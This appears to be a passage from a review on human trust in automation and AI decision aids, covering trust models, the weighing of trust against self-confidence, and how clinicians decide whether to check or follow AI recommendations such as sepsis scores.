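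A fault in one automatic controller also did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. The presence of a fault most affected participants' ratings of process, while changes in output most affected their ratings of performance. If doctors respond similarly, a missed case of sepsis would not make them doubt the hospital's other prediction programs. And if their trust recovers gradually, a survey the day after the missed case would exaggerate the lasting damage.

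Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody explained why trust should be a simple weighted sum of these terms, or tested whether it is. The equation also needs measures of performance and faults that suit the task. An emergency department, for example, has no equivalent of output divided by input, so the equation may apply only to the plant for which Lee and Moray devised it.

### A Bayesian model of trust

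A newer group of models represents trust as an estimate that a person updates after each success or failure. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. They can be read as the amounts of good and bad evidence a person has, counting the expectations they started with. The model's prediction of trust is the average of the distribution:

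trust = *α*/(*α* + *β*)

Each success adds a weight *w*ˢ to *α*, and each failure adds a weight *w*ᶠ to *β*. Both weights can differ from person to person.

Suppose the doctor starts with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2, as if she had seen eight good results and two bad ones. Her trust is 8/10 = 0.80. A success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 5, a ratio chosen only for illustration.

| Stage | *α* | *β* | Trust |
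|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first alert | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After ten successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 18 | 7 | 0.72 |
| After ten more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |
| After another 35 successes | 63 | 7 | 0.90 |

The failure leaves her with less trust than she had at the start. She needs ten successes to return to 0.80 and 45 to return to 0.90.

In the model, trust also becomes more stable with experience. If the doctor had seen 100 successes before the failure instead of ten, her trust would have fallen only from about 0.98 to 0.94, because one event counts for less against a larger total. In Lee and Moray's equation, however, a fault lowers trust by the same amount on the sixtieth trial as on the first.

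If the program's reliability *r* stays constant, trust in the model eventually settles at

*rw*ˢ/(*rw*ˢ + (1 − *r*)*w*ᶠ)

With equal weights, trust settles at *r*, the program's reliability. With the doctor's weights and a program that is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 5), or about 0.64. More experience would not correct her undertrust, because she would count every new failure five times.

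Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while searching the drones' images for threats. The drones gave warnings that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, Guo and Yang fitted the model to that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and used data from the other 38 participants to estimate which weights were plausible. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a simplified version of Lee and Moray's model that used only the drones' record of successes and failures.

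The model didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that rose and fell, and "disbelievers" had little trust throughout. One of the two sorting measures was the model's own prediction error, so an oscillator is partly just someone whose trust the model predicts badly. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) again finds three types and presents a model for predicting a person's type in advance.

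The harder problem for medicine is the model's assumption that people learn immediately whether the system succeeded. Participants in the drone experiment did, but a doctor may wait days for a blood culture, or never find out once she has treated the patient. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates its estimate of trust at every time step of a robot's task, which requires even more feedback.

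### How much more do failures count?

Several findings support giving failures more weight than successes. Guo and Yang estimated the two weights from the drone data and generally found a larger one for failures. Lee and See cite Muir and Moray's finding that trust tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour, and note that bad experiences also count for more between people. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports an experiment with a table-clearing robot in which people who trusted the robot more lost more trust when it failed, and those who trusted it less gained more when it succeeded.

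This last pattern can arise without any bias against failures. If the doctor's trust is 0.90, with *α* = 18 and *β* = 2, and successes and failures each have a weight of 1, a success raises her trust to 19/21, or 0.905, while a failure lowers it to 18/21, or 0.857. The loss is nine times the gain because she expected a success and learned little from it. A drop that looks like an overreaction may therefore be what the evidence warrants. Guo and Yang's estimates are better evidence of unequal weights, because their model already accounts for a person's trust before the failure.

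Some failures also damage trust more than others. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. People can learn to work with a constant error. If the sepsis program scored every dialysis patient too high, the doctor could allow for that and still trust it for everyone else. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues mention that failures on easy tasks damage trust more than failures on difficult ones. A program that misses a patient any medical student would recognise as septic loses more trust than one that misses a case the consultants also missed.

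The order of events also affects trust. In the Beta model, ten successes and one failure lead to the same trust in any order, because the model only adds them up. But in one experiment that Lee and See cite, people continued to trust and use automation less if it started out unreliable and then improved, while trust held up better if reliability started high and declined. If a hospital introduces a program before it works well, staff may trust and use it less long after the developers have fixed it. A visible error can also lead to algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better.

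### From one task to the next

Many people now use one AI system for unrelated tasks, so their experience with one task may affect how much they trust it with another. Biswas and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment mainly to study this. The 240 participants, all US adults, each did three tasks in varying order: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials, for a total of 7,200 across all participants.

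Participants could use the same simulated assistant throughout. The researchers wrote its answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

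Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. If one participant's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher than another's, their estimate at the start of the next task was about 3 points higher. The difference was about 4 points in a simpler analysis that did not separate out stable differences between participants. The assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference once the analysis included what the participant believed about it.

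Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. Participants knew only that the same assistant would help them again, and a system that does one thing badly may well be poorly made in general, so some carry-over would be sensible. The experiment can't show whether 3 points in 10 is too much, but it does show that functional specificity is hard to achieve when one assistant does everything. In the juice plant, where the controllers were separate, a fault in one didn't reduce trust in the others.

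Within each task, the participants learned too slowly. The researchers first asked each of them what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. From these replies, they calculated how firmly the person held the initial belief and how much each later answer should change it. For someone who starts like the doctor, with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2, one wrong answer should lower the estimate from 80% to 8/11, or about 73%. The participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which would mean a drop of between 3 and 4 points here. They moved between 47% and 52% as far as they should have, depending on the rule for excluding inconsistent replies.

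This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overreact to failures. However, the main analysis estimated a single rate for right and wrong answers, so failures may still have counted for more than successes. Guo and Yang's data are also ratings of trust, whereas these estimates of accuracy are what Lee and See call beliefs. A mistake could worsen a person's attitude towards a system more than it lowers their estimate of how often the system is right. Biswas and colleagues also collected trust ratings after every trial, so their data might help to test this.

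Participants were more likely to hand a question to the assistant if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they were confident in their own answer. With self-confidence held constant, believing the assistant to be 10 points more accurate raised the odds of handing over a question by about 21%.

### When distrust cuts off the evidence

The participants in that experiment saw the assistant's answer whether or not they had used it, but outside the laboratory, people often learn what a system can do only by relying on it. Lee and See describe a closed loop in which trust affects use and use affects trust. If an operator distrusts an automatic pump controller and runs the pump by hand, he can't see how the controller would have performed, so his trust is unlikely to grow. They suggest this is one reason trust in the juice plant failed to recover fully when reliability improved.

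The Beta model illustrates this loop. After the program's failure, the doctor's trust is 0.72. Suppose she uses or watches the program only when her trust is at least 0.75. She then sees no more successes or failures, so her trust stays at 0.72 permanently. If she had kept watching, three successes in a row would have raised it to 21/28, or 0.75.

The loop can also magnify small differences. If two operators begin with almost the same trust, one may have just enough to switch the automation on and come to trust it more as it performs well, while the other stays with manual control and learns nothing about it. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that very few operators of a simulated plant switched to automatic control when disturbances hampered their manual control. They continued by hand even when this led to a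 catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) presents a formal model of such repeated choices, in which an operator's preference at any moment depends partly on the preference just before it.

People may also check a trusted system less often, so they miss some of its faults and go on trusting it. In the Beta model, a failure that the doctor never notices adds nothing to *β*.

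The strength of the loop depends on the kind of system. An operator can't observe how a pump controller performs while it is switched off, but people can watch a program that only provides information even if they don't follow its advice. In the last of four experiments in Lee's dissertation, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which would give them the evidence they need to change their minds. The sepsis score is on the screen whether the doctor uses it or not. She could note it, make her own decision and compare the two when the blood cultures come back. If she closes each alert without reading it, her distrust will last even if the program improves.

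## How trust affects use when the outcome is uncertain

A doctor who reads a program's alerts still has to decide each time whether to follow the program or her own judgment. Her choice depends on both how much she trusts the program and how well she thinks she would do without it.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The best-known evidence on this choice comes from Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, which drew on Lee's dissertation. Operators in the simulated juice plant rated both their trust in the three automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control. In general, they used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and worked by hand when it didn't.

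Lee and Moray used these ratings in a model of how each operator's use of the automation changed over time. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers, which is high for a model of human choices. Only some of this is due to trust. Gao and Lee explain that use also depended on how much the operator had used the automation before and on a personal bias towards one kind of control. Someone who ran a pump automatically on the last trial will probably do so on the next, so a model that includes past use can predict well even if the ratings add little. In a further experiment with different faults, Lee found the same pattern, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

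Reliance has inertia, as trust does. Gao and Lee represent this with a threshold, *θ*. An operator's preference for automation is their trust minus their self-confidence. The operator switches the automation on only when this difference rises above *θ*, and off only when it falls below −*θ*. In between, they leave it as it is. For example, if a doctor rates both attitudes out of 10, her self-confidence stays at 6 and her threshold is 1 point, she switches the automation on when her trust rises above 7 and off when it falls below 5.

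| Week | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | She relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 | the program |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 | the program |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 | the program |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6.0 | −1.5 | herself |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 | herself |
| 6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 | herself |
| 7 | 7.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 | the program |

Her ratings are the same in weeks 3 and 5, but she relies on the program in one and on herself in the other, so no one could tell from her ratings alone when she relied on the program.

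Gao and Lee compared their model with the behaviour of 24 people who controlled a version of the juice plant over 38 trials. These people tended to spend a whole trial in one mode. In the condition that the model fitted best, it accounted for 79% of the variance, but only 6% when Gao and Lee set the threshold to zero. When they instead removed the inertia of trust and self-confidence, the model still accounted for 77%. This suggests that people stayed in one mode mainly because they were reluctant to switch, and less because their trust and self-confidence changed slowly. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because Gao and Lee chose some of the model's values to fit the same data.

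Effort does not explain the reluctance to switch to automatic control well, at least in the juice plant. Lee and Moray saw operators persist with failing manual control even though switching would have taken no more keystrokes than another manual command.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence on a larger group of 150 undergraduates. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it filling up while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An automatic alert could signal when to dispatch, and it was right for 13 of every 15 trucks. After trying the task with and without the alert, participants chose whether to have it for the next block. They made this choice once in an easy version of the task and once in a difficult one.

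Participants who turned the alert down both times had less trust in it and more self-confidence than the others. The difference between the trust and self-confidence ratings separated those who used the alert never, once or twice more clearly than either rating alone. Patton asked for the ratings after each choice to avoid influencing it, so working with or without the alert may have affected the ratings.

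Patton's results also show that the comparison isn't a strict rule. On average, participants rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on a 10-point scale, yet they chose to switch the alert on more than half the time. One possible explanation is that a point of trust affected their choices more than a point of self-confidence. Similarly, in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, beliefs about the AI's accuracy mattered more than self-confidence. Another explanation is that Patton's participants gave up very little by using the alert, since they could still look at the truck.

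### Accepting a recommendation or checking it

Similarly, the doctor can check the score before deciding whether to follow it, for example by examining the patient again or ordering another blood test. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the probability *p*, as she sees it, that the recommendation is right, the loss *L* if she acts on a wrong one, the chance *d* that a check would catch the error, and the loss *c* from the check itself, in the same units as *L*.

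The recommendation is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so a check saves her (1 − *p*)*dL* on average. She should accept the recommendation unchecked when

(1 − *p*)*dL* < *c*

Suppose a user believes that a program's recommendation about a person is right 95% of the time, and that a check catches 80% of errors. An error does 100 units of harm, and a check takes time worth 5 units. Checking prevents an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units of harm. This is less than 5, so she should accept the recommendation and spend the time on someone else.

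But this patient takes a drug that keeps his heart rate down, and for patients like him the program is right only 80% of the time. The gain from checking is then 0.20 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, so she should check. With these values, she should check whenever the accuracy is below 1 − *c*/(*dL*) = 93.75%. The decision depends on how accurate the program is for this patient, so her trust needs functional specificity. Relying on the overall accuracy leads her to the wrong decision, even though her belief about it is perfectly calibrated.

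The harm from this mistake adds up over many patients. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients take such a drug, and that the program makes 20 errors among them and 30 among the other 900. Its overall accuracy is then 95%.

| Policy | Errors that remain | Loss from errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Check everybody | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
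| Check only patients on the drug | 34 | 3,400 | 500 | 3,900 |

If a hospital told its doctors to trust the program less, it would push them from the first policy towards the second, which is worse. Telling them which patients the program handles badly would work better. Displaying the program's uncertainty about each patient might also show them this, if the uncertainty is higher in the cases where the program is unreliable.

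The rule simplifies the decision. For example, it ignores the harm a check can do, since the doctor may wrongly overrule a correct recommendation. If she does this in a fraction *f* of the cases in which the program is right, and each such mistake also carries a loss of 100, the right-hand side of the rule becomes *c* + 100*pf*. For the patient on the drug, checking stops being worthwhile once *f* exceeds about 14%. Patton cites several experiments in which people using an automated aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, because they failed to recognise when it was right.

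The rule also counts only a check's benefit to the current patient. The doctor learns about the program from each check too, so a new program warrants more checking than the rule calls for. The rule also assumes that she asks each time how accurate the program is, but if Luhmann and Frederiksen are right about trust, a doctor who trusts the program fully no longer asks that question.

Self-confidence also enters the rule, as the doctor's own estimate of *d*. A doctor who doubts that she would spot the program's mistakes has less reason to look for them. She may be wrong about this. According to Patton, Victor Riley found in an experiment in the 1990s that people's self-confidence is a poor guide to their competence. In Patton's own experiment, participants dispatched 63% of trucks on time in the easy version and 57% in the difficult one, but their self-confidence did not fall significantly.

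### How closely reliance follows trust ratings

If people decided by comparing trust with self-confidence, or by a rule like the one above, those with more trust should rely on a system more. Patton reviewed human-factors papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording behaviour. She lists 25 correlations between the two, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Their average is 0.15, so differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also describe the average correlation as quite low and conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

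A correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance is weak. If both follow a bell curve and two doctors are picked at random from a large hospital, the one with more trust will also rely on the program more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An administrator would therefore learn very little from a trust survey about which doctors were following the program too readily.

This average is rough. Some of the correlations come from the same participants, two come from a group of only six people, and Patton notes that one paper gave no figure for a nonsignificant correlation, which may have distorted the average slightly. But with an average of 0.15, the true relationship would be strong only if the error were large.

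The low correlation looks hard to reconcile with Lee and Moray's model, which accounted for most of the variance in use. Patton's list includes three correlations from other work by Lee and Moray, on 18 people, and all three are negative. The results may differ because the correlations compare people, showing whether those who trust more also rely more, while the model tracks each person over time and allows for individual biases.

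For example, one doctor may rate her trust in a diagnostic program at 7, 8 and 9 in successive months and follow 40%, 50% and 60% of its alerts. Her colleague gives ratings of 4, 5 and 6 and follows 60%, 70% and 80%. Each follows 10 percentage points more of the alerts for every point her trust rises. But the doctor who trusts the program more follows fewer alerts, so comparing the two would suggest that trust reduces reliance. The difference could be because the first doctor gives generous ratings, or because she is a better diagnostician and needs the program less.

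Another reason for the low correlations is that participants in a typical experiment all use the same system. If its errors are obvious, nearly everyone will trust it to a similar degree, and small differences in their ratings can't predict much. Trust and reliance do move together when experimenters change the system itself. In the studies that Patton reviewed, both rose as the automation became more reliable, though Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

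Behaviour may also lag behind attitudes when a system gets worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of decisions made with AI. Only one, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to errors by the AI, and their reliance fell less than their trust. Fike and colleagues point out that few of the studies measured what people did after errors. If the experiment's result holds more widely, a hospital that surveys its staff after a program has failed might find that their trust has dropped and wrongly assume that they have become careful.

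Trust may be more closely related to checking than to reliance. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, and she suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The checking rule would predict a negative correlation, since a higher *p* makes a check less worthwhile. But the figure comes from two experiments, with 35 and six participants. Patton left out a third experiment because it measured how often people looked up extra information, which takes more effort than a glance. In that experiment, people with more trust looked up information more often, and including it weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

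### Workload, time and accountability

Trust determines only *p* in the checking rule. A change in the other quantities can alter what the doctor does while her trust stays the same, which weakens the link between trust ratings and behaviour.

Workload mostly affects *c*, the loss from making a check. On a quiet night, a second examination takes the doctor a few minutes. When the department is full, those minutes come from another patient who may be just as ill. If *c* rises from 5 to 20, she should accept the recommendation even for the patient on the heart drug, where a check gains 16.

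Some experiments fit this account. Patton describes one by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked at an automated task less as their workload increased, although their trust in the automation fell. In another, by Zhang and Yang, people also looked less under a higher load, but their trust stayed the same. In a third, people under a high load trusted the automation more and agreed more with its alerts, but were less willing to accept its silence as a sign that all was well. Patton considers the findings on workload inconclusive, partly because the researchers reported too few figures for a proper comparison.

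A recent experiment with professionals also suggests that circumstances can matter more than attitudes. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators worked through four trials of a computer simulation that required them to do several flight tasks at once. They could hand any of four tasks to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable, and did so sometimes on their own initiative and sometimes because the system prompted them.

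Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher, and more likely to hand over tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target, without being prompted. Trust may still have had an effect, because seventeen people are too few to detect a correlation as small as 0.15. The effects of workload and task type were large enough to detect even in this small group.

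Time pressure can keep people from using automation they trust, but it can also make them rely on it more. The effect probably depends on which option is quickest. When a sepsis score is already on the screen, for example, a hurried doctor can save time by following it. If she had to type in a dozen measurements to get the score, the same hurry would lead her to decide without it.

Accountability can have similar effects by changing *L*. If the doctor expects a formal inquiry when she acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, she might count this as an extra loss of 50. The gain from checking a typical recommendation then rises from 4 to 0.05 × 0.8 × 150 = 6, which is enough to make checking worthwhile, so she checks recommendations she would otherwise have followed at once. If the hospital instead questioned only doctors who wrongly overruled the program, following it would protect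 her even when she believed it was mistaken.

These consequences follow from the rule, not from experiments, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying laboratory results to a hospital. The students in Patton's warehouse were not accountable to anyone for a late truck, whereas a clinician's intention to follow an AI system depends partly on who will be held responsible for the result.

### When the outcome is hard to predict

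Some outcomes are so hard to predict that even the best possible program would often be wrong. For example, nobody can say exactly how long a patient with heart failure will stay in hospital, because that depends on infections, family circumstances and much else that has yet to happen.

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that people turn away from algorithms when outcomes are uncertain, even though their own guesses are poor too. In their account, people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one. People therefore choose the method that seems most likely to get the answer almost exactly right, even if another method has smaller errors on average.

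Suppose the doctor can ask either an algorithm or an experienced colleague how many days a patient will stay. The algorithm is always wrong by two days. The colleague is exactly right for four patients in ten and wrong by four days for the other six, so his average error is larger, at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 days. But suppose the doctor's dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error in days, so that an error of four days feels only twice as bad as an error of one day. Her average dissatisfaction is then √2, or about 1.41, with the algorithm and 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 with the colleague, so she prefers the colleague.

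When hospital stays are easy to predict, the same doctor may prefer the algorithm. If the algorithm is exactly right for nine patients in ten, her colleague is exactly right for six in ten, and both are off by one day for the rest, the algorithm has a smaller average error and a better chance of being perfect. On this account, uncertainty reduces the use of algorithms because it removes their chance of giving a perfect answer, while a human expert still seems to have one.

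Whether the doctor's preference is a mistake depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. She should choose her colleague if the hospital can use a forecast only when it is exactly right, but the algorithm if every extra day of error does the same harm. In much of medicine, harm grows faster than the size of the error. A dose that is slightly too high may do nothing, while one that is ten times too high can kill. People who become less sensitive to errors as the errors grow would then choose badly when the possible harm is greatest.

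An experiment on trip planning found that uncertainty had the opposite effect on behaviour. Salimzadeh and colleagues asked 258 people to plan trips with the help of an AI system. The tasks differed in complexity (how much information people had to deal with) and uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcome was). When tasks were complex and uncertain, participants relied on the AI more and their reliance was less appropriate, but their trust in it didn't change.

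Because trust stayed the same, something else must have increased their reliance. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. This may still be true of differences between people or systems, but it doesn't explain why reliance rose on harder tasks while trust stayed the same. The checking rule offers a possible explanation. Suppose that for a simple trip the AI is right 90% of the time and a check catches 80% of its errors. On a common scale, the effort of a check is 5 and the harm from an error is 100. A check then prevents an expected harm of 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8, which is more than the effort, so it is worthwhile. Now suppose that for a complex and uncertain trip the AI is right only 80% of the time, the traveller can catch only 30% of its errors, and the effort of a check rises to 8 because there is more to read. A check then prevents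 an expected harm of 0.20 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, which is less than the effort, so checking is no longer worthwhile even though the AI is less accurate.

Salimzadeh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it makes their participants seem more deliberate than they probably were. The participants may simply have found the harder task tiring. Either way, they accepted more of the AI's answers when those answers deserved more scrutiny.

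The two findings are compatible because participants faced different choices. Dietvorst and Bharti consider a choice between two methods, in which human judgment offers some hope of a perfect answer. In the trip-planning experiment, participants had an AI system to help them with a task. Their alternative was to work through a lot of information themselves, with little prospect of getting everything right. The effect that Salimzadeh and colleagues report is also for tasks that were both complex and uncertain, so the amount of information may have contributed more to it than the unpredictable outcome.

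According to Patton's review, people have usually depended more on automation as tasks became harder when the automation was always present, though a few studies found the reverse. Earlier studies in which people had to decide whether to switch automation on found no effect of difficulty, but one of those studies had only ten participants.

In Patton's warehouse, difficulty made no significant difference to how many people chose the alert. In her second experiment, participants had to identify hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed only between the easiest and the hardest. For the third, she changed how difficult the task seemed without changing how difficult it was, and found that the workload people perceived affected their use. A hard task therefore seems to increase reliance only if people notice that it is hard. (Difficulty is not the same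 as uncertainty, however, because a ship is hostile or not however hard it is to tell.)

Fike and colleagues describe an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which people trusted AI advice less than human advice when the risk was high, but the risk changed their stated trust more than their reliance. When a decision is both risky and hard to check, the checking rule gives people a reason to check more, because higher stakes mean a larger *L*, and a reason to check less, because checking is difficult.

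On this evidence, uncertainty is likely to make people rely more on an AI system when they already have its answer, find the problem difficult to work on themselves and cannot easily check the result. It is likely to make them rely less on one when they choose a method in advance and believe that a human expert might get the answer exactly right. The same doctor could respond in both ways. She might vote against buying a program that forecasts how long patients will stay, because its forecasts are often wrong by two days and an experienced nurse is sometimes exactly right. But when her department is full and she cannot explain a patient's symptoms, she might accept an AI system's sepsis score without checking it.

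## How clinicians decide whether to follow an AI recommendation

Suppose a doctor examines a man with a fever before she looks at his sepsis score. He seems tired but not very ill, and she thinks he has a virus and can go home. Then she opens his record and finds a high score. Checking it could mean recomputing it, reading the study that tested the program to see how often high scores are wrong, or asking a senior colleague to look at the patient. She doesn't have time for all three and doesn't know how to recompute the score, so she has to trust whatever she doesn't check.

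### Whether to consult the program

In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine health records to identify people with chest complaints who don't have coronary artery disease and could be spared a scan. Five of the cardiologists doubted they would have time for it and expected to use it only when they were unsure. One said that assessing an obese, diabetic smoker took two minutes and that entering data into an algorithm would add nothing.

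This saves time, but it works only if doctors know which cases are doubtful. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (2023) points out that physicians may see no need for advice when a case looks routine but is hard to diagnose. The man with the fever could be such a case. The doctor felt fairly sure about him, so under the cardiologists' policy she would have sent him home without seeing his score.

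In interviews held in 2020 and 2021, the cardiologists described what they expected to do with ARGUS. Most research on this stage likewise measures clinicians' intention to use AI. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 samples from 17 such studies, with 3,871 participants. Ten of the samples, with 1,840 people, measured trust, which had a correlation of 0.73 with intention (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.82) after a correction for measurement error. Expected performance, the belief that a system will improve one's work, had a correlation of 0.66 (0.59 to 0.73).

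Those two intervals overlap, so the correlations alone don't show that trust matters more. Dingel and colleagues therefore also used a method that divides the explained variance in intention among correlated predictors. In the three models that included trust, it accounted for 29% to 35% of the explained variance, and expected performance for 19% to 23%. Two of these models also included "facilitating conditions", such as technical support, which likewise accounted for more of the explained variance than expected performance did.

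The correlation of 0.73 is much higher than the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and reliance. This is probably mainly because intention, like trust, is measured by questionnaire. People who tend to give high ratings will give them for both, and nobody has to act on a recommendation that might harm a patient. Some of the trust questions are also about performance. Dingel and colleagues quote one about whether AI could provide a "completely accurate" diagnosis service. If trust includes expectations about performance, it's less surprising that it predicts intention better than those expectations do alone.

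Only three of the samples, with 478 people, measured actual use. In those samples, the corrected correlation between intention and use was high, at 0.85, but the interval ran from 0.63 to 1.00. Even daily use of a program doesn't mean that a doctor follows its advice about a particular patient.

*Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2023), a survey of 265 US clinicians, also found little role for trust once it took other beliefs into account. Of those surveyed, 17% had used AI in their practice. Clinicians who expected AI to reduce their workload were much more favourable to basing decisions on it (standardised coefficient 0.74), and those who saw more risk were less favourable (−0.35). The coefficient for trust was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Clinicians who expected less work also trusted AI more, so trust may have explained little that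 expected workload did not. The survey also measured trust with a single question, which makes a weak result more likely.

### Making sense of the output

The doctor has opened the record and seen the high score. She can't recompute it, so to use it she has to trust that the program did what its developers meant it to do. But she can look for signs that the number makes sense.

For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online clinic in Denmark, while each tried out an AI model on four invented patients. The model uses questionnaire answers and personal details to estimate how likely a person is to need treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It calculates every prediction 100 times, each time with a random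 5% of its units switched off, and the screen shows how much the results vary. A wide spread means the prediction is uncertain. The screen also lists the answers that counted for and against each treatment.

Kelly and colleagues describe how the psychologists first had some hope that the tool would be useful, then tried to make sense of it, then considered what could go wrong, and finally decided under what conditions they would rely on it.

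To make sense of a prediction, the psychologists compared the model's reasons with the patient's record. One of the invented patients was hard to assess because he had low scores on every questionnaire. The model's explanation pointed to a single answer in which he reported a phobia, and several of the psychologists realised that they had overlooked it. Checking a reason takes seconds and can reveal a mistake by either the clinician or the model, but it only tests whether the reason is plausible. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports an experiment in which explanations did not significantly increase how far doctors followed the AI's suggestions. It also cites a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations failed to protect users from deliberately bad advice.

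When the psychologists considered the risks, they looked at the spread of the predictions. One wanted the team to review any case where the spreads for two treatments overlapped too much. All five also worried that the model couldn't read what applicants had written in their own words, where the psychologists often found the most important information. One said they would need to know that the prediction took the risk of suicide into account.

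The clinicians would let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but they didn't want it to turn anyone away or make a diagnosis. This limits the model to decisions where its mistakes do the least harm, although one psychologist objected that an unnecessary interview can also do harm, because a patient may open up for an hour and then hear that the clinic can't help.

The interview questions may have partly shaped this sequence. Kelly and colleagues think it emerged from free use of the tool, but their questions also moved from first impressions to explanations and then to trust. The interviews illustrate such a sequence and the checks people leave out, but all five participants were already fairly positive about AI, so the study can't show how a sceptical clinician would go through the same steps.

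### What a validation study would add

The interviewers gave the psychologists no figures on the model's accuracy. The psychologists judged it largely by whether they agreed with it. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and added that both of them might be wrong.

That doubt was justified, because the developers had trained the model on the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for past patients. In tests on records not used in training, the model matched the psychologists' choices 79% of the time on average across the four treatments. A psychologist from the same clinic was therefore likely to agree with the model, and their agreement is weak evidence that the chosen treatment would help the patient most.

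With a validation study, the doctor in the emergency department would know how far to change her mind. Suppose that after examining the man she thought he had a 10% chance of sepsis, and that the program gives a high score to 80% of patients who have it. Among 100 patients like him, ten have sepsis and eight of those get a high score. How likely he is to have sepsis if he gets a high score depends on how many of the other 90 also get one.

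| Patients without sepsis who get a high score | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that this patient has sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| 40% | 8 | 36 | 18% |

If she would start antibiotics at any probability above 30%, she should treat him in the first two cases but not in the third. Without the study, she can't tell which case applies. She may also count the same evidence twice. The calculation assumes that the score adds new information, but if she estimated 10% because his pulse was normal, and the program also used his pulse, part of the score reflects evidence she has already counted.

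Drogt and colleagues interviewed 11 cardiologists, ten of whom named validity as a condition for trusting ARGUS. One wanted proof that patients of all kinds would do better if doctors used it. Another would be satisfied once researchers had properly validated the algorithm and it had entered the clinical guidelines. This second cardiologist trusts a guideline committee to have read the study. Such system trust is a reasonable way to save time, but the committee can't know which patients will come to the emergency department. The same cardiologist pointed out that a tool validated in one group of patients doesn't always apply to an individual patient.

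### When the program agrees

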